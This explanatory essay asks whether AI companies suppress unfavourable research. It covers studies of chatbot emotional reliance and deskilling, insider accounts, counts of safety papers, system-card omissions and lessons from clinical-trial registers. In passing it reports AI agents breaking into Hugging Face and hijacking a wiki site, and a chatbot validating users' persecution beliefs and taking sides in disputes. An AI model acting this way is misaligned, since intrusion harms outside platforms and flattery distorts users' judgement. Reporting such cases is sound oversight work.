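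### Unfavourable results that AI companies published

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published research that reflects badly on their products. Two of these projects were about people who rely on a chatbot emotionally or for personal decisions, and another was about what programmers learn when AI helps them.

#### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a voice for ChatGPT that sighed, paused for breath and flirted. Outside testers with early access told it "I'll miss you" when they finished, according to The New York Times. OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study how the chatbot affected users' emotional well-being. They published the results in March 2025.

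For its part of the work, OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 users and used automated tools to analyze over three million conversations. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional exchanges. The MIT team led a four-week experiment in which 981 people had to use ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

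The type of voice made less difference than the researchers had expected. In every group, the people who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people by the end.

That result doesn't show that ChatGPT made them lonely. The researchers assigned the voice and conversation topic at random, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. The experiment also had no control group that avoided chatbots. OpenAI could have used either objection to withhold the paper, much as Meta cited a flawed method for Project Mercury, but OpenAI published the finding with its limits. It may have had less choice than Meta, because academics at another institution had helped collect the data and were writing their own paper.

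In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 1.2 million people. It published the estimate together with an updated model, which it said gave far fewer undesirable answers in such conversations.

#### Users who regretted following Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on conversations in which its model Claude might weaken a person's judgement. The researchers used an AI classifier to screen about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions.

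| What Claude might distort | Example | Severe cases | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's theory that people are persecuting them | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner toxic on one side's account | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Actions | Claude writes a message to a relative, and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

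Severe cases were a small share of Claude's conversations, but the total number of conversations is very large. Severe cases were more common when people discussed relationships or their way of life, and they had become more frequent over the previous year. Some users later told Claude they regretted acting on its words, including one who said, "You made me do stupid things."

Users also tended to rate these potentially harmful conversations more highly than others, which may be the most awkward finding for Anthropic. Training a model to earn good ratings could make the problem worse, and correcting the problem could make customers less satisfied. However, the classifier mostly measured the potential for harm, because the conversations usually didn't show what people did afterwards.

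#### What programmers learned

Anthropic published a smaller experiment in the same month. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, learn an unfamiliar library (a set of ready-made code). Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library.

The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so the more curious programmers may also have been the better learners.

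Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, so the difference between the two groups is good evidence of cause and effect. The study covered one short task and a quiz straight afterwards, so it did not measure what someone would remember after a year on the job. It also did not test Anthropic's product directly. Participants used a chat assistant that ran on an OpenAI model, although Saunders describes them as using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Shen and Tamkin expected agents like Claude Code, which do more of the work themselves, to have a larger effect on learning.

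#### Why these papers do not rule out selection

OpenAI and Anthropic both published these unfavourable findings, so neither had a blanket ban on bad news. Either company could still have published selectively, releasing a few unfavourable papers and withholding many more. Outsiders cannot count the withheld papers, so they might think such a company admirably frank.

The unfavourable papers a company does release may also be the mildest. It would most easily approve a bad result that affected few users, applied equally to competitors or came with a remedy. The October 2025 figures on suicidal users fit the rule that Sun's sources described, because OpenAI announced the problem and an improved model on the same day. The study with MIT fits less well, because it reported a problem with heavy use for which OpenAI had no ready solution. This is evidence against a strict rule in March 2025, but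 the company could have adopted one later.

Companies can also benefit from admitting faults. Saunders thinks Anthropic publishes more uncomfortable findings than OpenAI does, but he calls this partly a strategic choice, because Anthropic has built some of its reputation on such findings. A customer who has read about users' regrets may be more likely to believe Anthropic when it reports good news. The findings are still useful, and a company that competes on candour has a reason to keep publishing them. But it could still withhold a result that would hurt it more than a reputation for honesty helps it. Saunders also mentions an internal survey of Anthropic's employees that became public only through a leak in April 2026.

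### How far to trust the insiders

The number of sources in a news report can overstate how much independent evidence there is. WIRED's four sources may all have known the same small team and discussed Cunningham's message with each other before any of them spoke to a reporter. Journalists usually know who their anonymous sources are and can ask how they learned something, but readers don't know whether the person who described a dropped project had worked on it or heard about it from someone else.

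Google's 2020 review is the most convincing case because it depends least on the sources' word. Reuters saw a draft, and anyone can read the published version. The DeepMind report and the account of Lehane's five projects may be equally accurate, but outsiders have no draft to compare with a final paper.

People who leave a company after a dispute have a reason to explain it in a way that flatters them. A researcher whose paper was weak may sincerely believe that the company feared its conclusions. Brundage now promotes independent auditing of AI companies, and evidence that they cannot be trusted to report on themselves helps his case. However, he gave his reasons for leaving more than a year before publishing *Frontier AI Auditing*, and he is more credible because he conceded that some limits were reasonable. Not all critics who leave allege suppression. Sharma resigned from Anthropic in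 February 2026, shortly after publishing the study of Claude's users. His open letter described pressure to set aside important values but did not say that the company had blocked his research.

Former employees may also have reasons to keep quiet. From at least 2019, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice became public in 2024 after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. The silence of people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints about publication.

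In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluator METR. The three said OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information.

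The case shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a company's motives, but it is not evidence of pre-publication review, because none of the three dismissed employees claimed that OpenAI had blocked a paper. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email, to which it had given her access for recruiting. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose its specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Without the messages in question, readers have to choose between the two accounts. In an open letter, the three warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. If they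 are right, reporters will have to rely even more on anonymous sources.

Outsiders can sometimes confirm a delay without insiders' help. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, recounts that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site and that the company reportedly knew about it for months. OpenAI disclosed the incident only after independent researchers revealed it, and has conceded that it needs clearer standards for such disclosures. Outsiders could not discover an unpublished study of job losses the same way, because it leaves no traces outside the company, whereas the agents left traces on a public website.

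Investigators may obtain better evidence. Nolan reported that by early October 2026, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The California inquiry concerns cybersecurity, so its investigators may never see the files on Lehane's five projects. Dated proposals and reviewers' comments in those files could show which of the studies existed and why they stopped.

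## What counts of AI companies' papers and reports show

Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI dropped the five projects that Sun's sources described, but they can count what AI companies have published. If companies hold back risk findings on a subject, they may publish unusually few papers about it.

The result of such a count depends on which companies and years researchers choose, how they decide whether a paper belongs to a company, and what topic they assign it. Suppose a paper about chatbots that flatter their users has one author at Anthropic and three at a university. Honest researchers could count it as a company paper, a quarter of one, or an academic paper. They could also classify its topic as alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), testing, or harm to users.

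### Eighty papers from three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, an early count by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, found 80 papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had released between January 2022 and July 2024 on building AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there. The researchers assigned each paper to the topic that fitted best.

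Thirty-one papers (39%) were about better ways to use human judgements in training. Another 19 (24%) were about interpretability, which tries to explain a model's internal workings. Ten covered robustness and nine covered safety tests. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on risks from several AI systems interacting, or on controlling a system that might act against its developer's wishes.

They suggest that reputation, regulation and usefulness influence what companies study. Human feedback helps with all three, because it makes a chatbot less likely to offend people or break the law and more helpful to customers. Research on stopping AI systems from seeking power has less commercial appeal, because the restrictions could also make a system worse at pursuing a customer's goals. Companies have reasons to study safety tests, which can reassure regulators, but they also have reasons to design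 tests that are easy to pass, so a large number of papers on testing is not necessarily reassuring.

This account of incentives is plausible, but the count doesn't test it. Interpretability papers may be common partly because they are relatively safe to publish, while robustness papers can help attackers. The count also cannot show whether companies neglect research on products already in use, because Delaney and colleagues deliberately excluded it.

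### A larger count that includes deployed products

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, compares research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, including research on deployed products. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by searching a research database for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model" and adding papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

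To find the safety and reliability papers, they first searched for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing", then had an OpenAI language model check the matches. That left 1,178 papers. A language model put each into one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment before release
- risks after release, including addictive or persuasive behaviour
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
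- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

The paper uses two counting methods. One counts whole papers, and the other divides each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four adds half a paper to OpenAI's total.

| Subset | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, counted whole | 795 | 383 |
| Other generative AI papers, counted whole | 6,104 | 2,157 |
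| Safety papers, divided by authorship | 438 | 255 |
| Other generative AI papers, divided by authorship | 3,140 | 1,272 |

The "other" papers, which Strauss and colleagues label "all generative AI", must exclude the safety papers for the four whole-paper figures to add up to 9,439. When authorship is divided, safety makes up about a sixth of the companies' 1,527 papers and an eighth of the universities' 3,578, so companies published proportionally more on safety.

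The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and testing. Policy and risks after release had consistently low priority, and research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at universities. When Strauss and colleagues used language models to examine the testing papers, only about 15% to 35% were classified as dealing substantively with systems in use.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for words linked to eight high-risk areas. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of the respective totals after dividing authorship. Dividing the figures for each area by the same totals shows where the gap comes from:

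| Area | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 0.4% | 0.5% |
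| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Medicine, misinformation and finance account for the whole gap. In the other five areas combined, companies published a slightly larger share than universities. Several of the universities have medical schools, which probably explains some of the difference in medicine. Companies published only six papers on behaviour, after dividing authorship, but this looks less suspicious because universities devoted almost the same share of their work to the subject.

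A keyword match also doesn't show that a paper studied a real product. A paper that tested a model on finance exam questions would match even if no bank had used the model. The behavioural search could miss a study of loneliness among chatbot users because it looked for words such as "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy". The count ended before OpenAI published *How People Use ChatGPT* and before Anthropic published its study of users who regretted following Claude.

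### Differences between the companies

With credit for jointly written papers divided, Google DeepMind wrote 969 of the companies' 1,527 papers, Microsoft 369, Meta and OpenAI 64 each, and Anthropic 62. The 4% figure therefore mostly describes Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It would not change much if OpenAI and Anthropic had published nothing on the high-risk areas, or several times the average.

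OpenAI and Anthropic have had much more influence than one would expect from their number of papers. OpenAI's papers had an average of 278 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. OpenAI's average may be too low, because the database apparently missed its paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Meta's total is probably also too low, because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from its website.

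Output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind if Meta's uncertain figures are set aside. Strauss and colleagues mention the reported restrictions on publishing, but also DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the group responsible for Gemini. Output also fell at Microsoft and at three universities, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, where a company's review policy cannot explain the decline. Some of the fall may have a shared cause, such as a delay in adding recent papers to the database.

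### Are companies avoiding the subject?

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial incentives not to publish research on harms from their products. If so, researchers without those incentives would probably publish noticeably more of it.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They were studying how research treats harm to Black communities, but they also recorded the kind of evidence each paper used. Of 2,182 safety papers, 93.8% relied on automated measurements, such as scores on a standard test. Only 0.8%, about 17 papers, used evidence from deployed systems, and 1.1% used data from participants.

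Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse or loss of control. They put discrimination and most other harms to people under ethics, where 4.8% of 4,226 papers used evidence from deployed systems. Across both groups, the share was still only about 3%. A paper may use such evidence without mentioning it in the abstract, so the true share could be higher.

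Their figures show that papers using evidence from deployed systems are rare across the conferences where both companies and academics publish. Because the figures don't separate company authors from academics, they cannot show that academics neglect deployed systems as much as companies do.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found a similar shortage of research on addiction to AI and on deskilling, the loss of abilities people no longer practise. They searched the technical documents of seven American and Chinese developers from 2022 to 2025 and found little about either subject. They also searched the papers at leading AI conferences, where only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 concerned threats to users' thinking or mental health. They found no paper on deskilling and only two on addiction.

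One reason could be that these harms are hard to measure. A researcher can show a violent chatbot reply to a reviewer, but loss of skill may take years to appear. Computer scientists who want to publish quickly may choose harms that are easier to measure, whether they work for a university or a company. Psychologists and doctors who study addiction may also publish in their own fields' journals, which neither conference count covers.

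University researchers usually also lack data on how millions of people use a chatbot, so they have to recruit volunteers or find conversations that someone has made public. This may explain why academics publish little about deployed products, but companies already have far better data. If companies publish no larger a share of papers on a subject than universities do, they are leaving much of what they could contribute unpublished.

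Academic research may also be a poor benchmark because companies influence it. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that universities follow the industry's choice of topics, partly because companies have more money and computing power and hire many of the best researchers. They say their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception, so this remains a hypothesis. If companies have led academics away from a subject, finding that both groups neglect it does not show that companies' incentives are harmless.

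The evidence indicates that AI companies publish little about their products in use compared with the data they hold, but the counts do not establish that the companies do so to hide harm.

#### Studies and results that a count misses

A count of papers leaves out studies that companies never published, which Delaney and colleagues acknowledge may be a significant limitation of their method. These counts also classify papers by subject or type of evidence, without recording whether the results were good or bad for the company. Eight papers on misinformation could all report that a model spreads it, or that a new filter stops it. Researchers could see selective publication in the antidepressant trials because they had both the missing studies and the direction of each result, neither of which is included in a count of AI papers by topic.

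Readers also cannot assume that someone has checked the published papers. In a pilot count for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), none of the alignment papers examined had independent verification.

### Safety tests before and after safeguards

Companies report many risk findings in system cards, the documents they issue with a model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards from their count of papers. The cards are easier to compare than papers because someone can check each one against a list of what it should contain.

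In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies tested models both before and after adding safeguards. The first test shows what a model can do, and the second shows how well the safeguards work. A model that refuses every request for help with a biological weapon may be unable to give useful help, or it may be very capable of helping but trained to refuse. Only the second model would become dangerous if someone stole it or found a way around its refusals.

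| Model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 | Results for a "low-refusal" version | No results |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 | No results | Results, but no specific refusal rates |
| Meta's Llama 3.1, weapons tests | One sentence, without saying which version Meta tested | Same sentence |
| Alibaba's Qwen2 | No results | Brief test of harmful requests |
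| DeepSeek-V3 | No results | No results |

Google's omission mattered because customers could retrain Gemini 1.5 on data of their choice and easily remove its safeguards. Meta's cybersecurity report described some models as "without guardrails", but those models still refused some requests, so the report's results may have understated what they could do.

Not all the omissions favoured the companies. Anthropic reported results for the version with fewer refusals, which would normally look more dangerous, and left out the test that could have shown its safeguards working. Readers also can't tell from a missing result whether a company skipped the test or ran it and kept the result private.

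These models are now old, and reporting on some subjects has improved. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about whether people can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. All three now publish relevant results. OpenAI even reported a notable decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, a model it was releasing. But the companies define and measure monitorability differently, so readers cannot easily tell whose models are easier to monitor.

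AI companies' papers and reports still largely omit other subjects. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, looked for model or system cards for 14 popular image and video generators. Among those with cards, only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety and abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. The paper warns that generators without this documentation may still have safeguards. But parents and regulators have no published test results to consult.

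In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) also found large gaps on child safety, deception and invented facts when they scored documents for five leading models. Their scoring gave extra weight to safety, so those subjects may have had more points to lose. They found 947 different section names across those documents and 100 other model cards, including 97 names for information about usage. A keyword search could easily miss information that a company had put under another heading.

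### The fall in transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. The team also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, whose low scores pulled down the average.

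Comparing only the companies scored in both years avoids the second problem, but not the first. From 2024 to 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. In 2024 companies had to submit their own reports, but in 2025 the researchers compiled Mistral's from public information, which probably explains some of its loss. Meta submitted a report but lost almost half its score. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025.

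Some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Most of the indicators cover matters like these rather than risk findings, so a low score is weak evidence of suppression. A company could publish every safety test and still lose points for not disclosing its data centres' water use.

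The index does support one part of Strauss and colleagues' argument. Wan and colleagues found that companies commonly published tests of a model's risks, though often with too little detail for others to repeat them. Companies disclosed much less about how people used the models after release and what effects that had.

### Missing and revised safety reports in 2026

An omission is easier to identify when a company has said in advance what it will report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that clear commitments about what a report will disclose matter more than the report's length. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories. One category was loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight.

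The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then checked the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. None gave a tier in any category, according to Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had published the unflattering result that Astra received the highest rating for cyber risk. But the older policy has no category for loss of control, so readers did not get the assessment OpenAI had promised. Readers also cannot tell from the missing tiers whether OpenAI had made the assessment privately or what it had found.

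A company can also change how readers should interpret its promise. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. OpenAI may always have meant this, but readers learned of it in the same document that declared the model compliant.

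The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern in which companies seem to set aside their commitments when these conflict with a release. The organisation looks for broken promises, so its cases do not show how often companies keep them.

Companies sometimes revise a report after publication. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and changed its section on alignment six days later. According to the card's change log, the new version explains which tests OpenAI built after training the model and warns that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. That warning, which was missing from the original card, makes the same results look less reassuring. Outsiders know that the framing changed because OpenAI dated and described the revision, whereas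 edits during pre-publication review normally leave no public record.

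## What registers, disclosure laws and whistleblower protection have achieved

Readers of a drug trial can often check whether the researchers changed what they set out to measure, because a public register shows the original plan. Most research inside technology companies has no such public record. For these companies, lawmakers have tried giving academics access to platforms' data, requiring AI developers to publish safety assessments, and protecting employees who report dangers.

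### How a register exposes missing results

A study register is a public list of studies that researchers enter before they know the results. Medical journal editors expect each entry to include an identifying number, the treatment and what it is compared with, the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, the planned number of patients, key dates and the funding source, according to *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials*.

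Suppose a company registers six one-year trials of a sleeping pill, with hours slept as the primary outcome. Four years later, journals have published three of them, all favourable. A doctor who relied on the journals alone would see three successes out of three. From the register, she can see that three other trials should have ended long ago, and she can ask the company what happened to them.

A reader can compare a trial's article with its register entry. If the entry lists how long patients slept but the article reports how rested they felt instead, somebody changed the outcome. Researchers needed documents from a lawsuit to compare the planned and published outcomes of the gabapentin trials.

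Registers work only if companies register studies before they know the results. Otherwise, they could register only the successful studies or pick the outcome that turned out best.

### From a journal rule to a federal law

Congress created the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, through a 1997 law that covered trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Researchers gained a stronger reason to use it in September 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include some of the leading medical journals, announced that they would refuse to publish unregistered trials. Researchers who began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005 had to register by the time enrolment started, and those with older trials had until September 13, according to *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research*. The editors required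 the register to be free to search and owned by a non-profit organisation. Only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified in 2004, according to *The ICMJE and URM*.

The editors' rule relies on companies wanting to publish good news. A company that wants to be able to report a success in a leading journal must disclose the trial's existence before the outcome is known. But the rule does not require anyone to release results, and it has little effect on a sponsor that never planned to publish in those journals.

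Researchers were slow to comply with registration requirements. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* cites a review in which only 3% of trials in 2009 and 21% in 2013 were registered in advance. More recent studies found rates of 59% in rheumatology and 69% among trials from Switzerland.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 went further than the editors by requiring sponsors of most FDA-regulated trials to register them and to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion, whether or not the results are favourable. Sponsors can post results that every journal has rejected, so rejection is no longer an excuse for leaving a trial unreported.

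More detailed regulations took effect in January 2017. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that the duty to report also applied to trials from the previous ten years, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

The law still exempts a lot of research that could reveal risks. The exemptions listed in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* include phase 1 trials, in which companies usually first test a drug's safety in people, and observational studies, which researchers often use to look for harms that are rare or slow to appear. Studies of tobacco products are also exempt.

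### Fifty-five heart trials

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). The paper examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones.

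Registration could plausibly have caused this fall. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, they could have reported nearly half of the trials as successes, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials might have compared drugs with more effective treatments, but about 60% used a placebo in both periods. Investigators might have become more willing to publish failures, but the institute's large trials were nearly always published in both periods. Two others were harder to dismiss: ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become much more involved in running the trials.

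The comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of these changes, because all the trials after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were. Anything else that changed around then could have produced the same figures. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design does not allow causal inferences.

Their tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Most of these investigators had probably started enrolling patients before they could register. Registration might still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it could not have affected how they designed the trials.

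The earlier trials also tended to measure outcomes that are easier to change. Ten of the 17 early successes were on outcomes such as weight, blood pressure or the condition of an artery, while only four of the later trials used a primary outcome of that kind. But this explains only part of the fall. By a rough sorting of the outcomes in Kaplan and Irvin's tables, successes on deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events also fell, from 7 of 14 trials to 1 of 21.

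It is also uncertain how far the result applies to company research. The main funder was a public agency with no product to sell, although companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. Kaplan and Irvin warn that their conclusions may not hold for industry-sponsored trials. They also counted trials that found a benefit, so a change in that count is little evidence of whether investigators became more open about harm.

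### Comparing registered trials with the FDA's verdicts

A fall in successes is an indirect sign of better reporting. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* measured reporting more directly by comparing articles with the FDA's assessments, as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants. It covered 183 trials that supported the FDA's approval of 30 heart and diabetes drugs between 2005 and 2014.

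| | Before the 2007 law | After the 2007 law |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 105 | 78 |
| Registered | 70% | 100% |
| Published | 89% | 97% |
| Published articles that agreed with the FDA | 84% | 97% |
| Trials the FDA judged positive | 76% | 91% |

Reporting clearly improved, but the last row makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the law. Before the law, 25 of the trials had results the FDA did not consider positive. Afterwards only seven did, so companies had far fewer disappointing results to hide or present as better than they were. Articles about successful trials usually agree with the FDA, so agreement would probably have risen even if no company had changed its behaviour.

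The share of positive trials also rose in this sample, whereas it fell in Kaplan and Irvin's. The two findings are compatible because this sample contains only trials of drugs good enough to win approval. But they show that a register does not automatically lead to more reported failures.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found less publication bias in trials of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions after the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, and concluded that the law had probably contributed to the decline. Lawsuits over drugs such as paroxetine and rofecoxib were also putting pressure on companies in those years.

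Framing has proved more persistent. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined large late-stage trials that leading journals published in 2016 and 2017. In 74% of them, at least one result in the article differed from the register. Some of these discrepancies may have been trivial, but the register at least allows readers to find them.

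There is also less sign of progress in the reporting of harms. *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* studied how fully trials of knee replacements reported adverse events and found no significant change when the 2017 regulations took effect.

### Late results and unpaid fines

Sponsors often miss the reporting deadline, which limits its value. In a Lancet study summarised by the University of Oxford (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials that were due to report under the new regulations between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of the trials, and 36% still had no results when the study ended. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

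Companies met the reporting deadline for 50% of their trials, compared with 31% for the US government and 34% for other sponsors, such as universities and hospitals. Sponsors with many trials were on time for 66%, and those with very few for 21%. This suggests that a lot of late reporting comes from weak administration rather than a wish to hide bad news, since a small university department has less to gain from secrecy than a drug company and is more likely to have nobody in charge of the paperwork.

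In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the register. That may be an improvement on the 36% in 2019, but the agency selected its trials differently. On March 30 it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials, to remind them of their duty to report results.

The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies were "far too often" suppressing unfavourable results. The 29.6% figure does not establish this, because it also covers publicly funded trials and an empty entry does not show whether the result was unfavourable. But patients lose the same information whether a sponsor hid a result or forgot to post it.

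The maximum fine is now $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026). A sponsor a year late with one trial could owe $5.5 million. DeVito and his colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $4 billion by September 2019, but they knew of no fines.

The FDA has since begun to use its powers, but gently. In April 2026, FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. The FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists those eight notices and no penalties. It also lists a response letter for six of the notices, dated three to ten months after the notice. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reported that the agency sent two more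 letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

Outsiders have partly made up for this. Because the FDA does not publicly track compliance, the Oxford group runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists each overdue trial and its sponsor. The group can identify overdue trials only because sponsors had to register them.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Social media companies have no equivalent register, but Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a way to investigate some of the same questions. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the service as one of these.

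Researchers can request two kinds of data. The first is public material, such as posts and the number of people who reacted to them. Academics and researchers at non-profit organisations can ask the company for this directly.

To get data that only the company can see, a researcher has to apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can protect the data. She also has to commit to publishing her results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it tells the company to provide the data.

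The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures companies take against them. These risks include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, so a study of late-night scrolling and sleep could qualify. The detailed rules list the results of companies' tests of new features as an example of data researchers might request.

A company can ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data, or if handing them over would seriously threaten security or confidential information such as trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative. This gives companies much less control than Meta had in the 2020 election study, where the academics needed its permission for every design. Companies must also publish an overview of the data they hold, which partly addresses the independent observer's complaint that outsiders cannot ask for data they don't know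 exist.

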